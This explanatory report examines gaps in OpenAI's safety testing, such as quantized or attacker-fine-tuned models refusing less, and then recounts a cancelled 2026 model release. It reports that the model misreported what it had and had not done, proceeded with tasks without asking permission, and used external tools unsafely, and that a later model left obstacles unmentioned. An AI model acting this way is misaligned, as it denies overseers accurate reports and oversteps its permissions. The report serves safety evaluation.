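The rule for quantized versions makes sense for dangerous capabilities, because rounding weights rarely makes a model more capable. It doesn't address a quantized model that has the same abilities but refuses less often. For a model above the High threshold, OpenAI has to show that the safeguards work, which may include refusals. If quantization weakened those refusals, the existing safeguards report might no longer apply, but somebody would have to test the quantized version to find out.

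The *Preparedness Framework*'s capability tests can't reveal lost refusals either, because OpenAI runs them on a version of the model that almost never refuses, to find out what an attacker could get out of it. Before releasing weights, OpenAI may also fine-tune the model as an attacker would. This anticipates some of the changes outsiders could make, but it doesn't test the versions they make.

OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the Model Report for each of its most capable models. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the EU Code. OpenAI may also run lighter tests when it releases an updated model, but the framework doesn't require them every time.

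A model that became more willing to help with petty fraud, or to guess at a missing number, wouldn't come near the thresholds in either framework. But these documents don't cover all of OpenAI's safety testing. Its account of the GPT-4o update describes separate launch tests that focus mostly on direct harm by malicious users. Those tests would probably cover many losses of refusal. They probably wouldn't cover a model that stopped declining to answer when it doesn't know, since that is closer to hallucination.

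### A release that OpenAI canceled

Alignment tests can stop a release even when the new model is better at its work. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but confirmed on September 28 that it wouldn't.

*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) explains the decision, based on an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The model was better than earlier ones at writing and at completing difficult tasks without human help, but it had regressed from its predecessor in two areas. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. It sometimes used external tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

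Both problems concern what a model does while it carries out a task, not whether it refuses a harmful request, so a standard refusal test would probably have missed them. This is another reason to test with tools switched on. The case also suggests that OpenAI's use of deception tests has changed. In early 2025, it used them mostly to track progress, but here deception was one of the main reasons it canceled a release.

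The comparison with an earlier release doesn't identify which change caused the regressions. OpenAI decided to work on the safety of future models instead of releasing this one. But it did release GPT-6.2 Astra in November, even though in two tests that model left obstacles unmentioned more often than GPT-6 Astra had.
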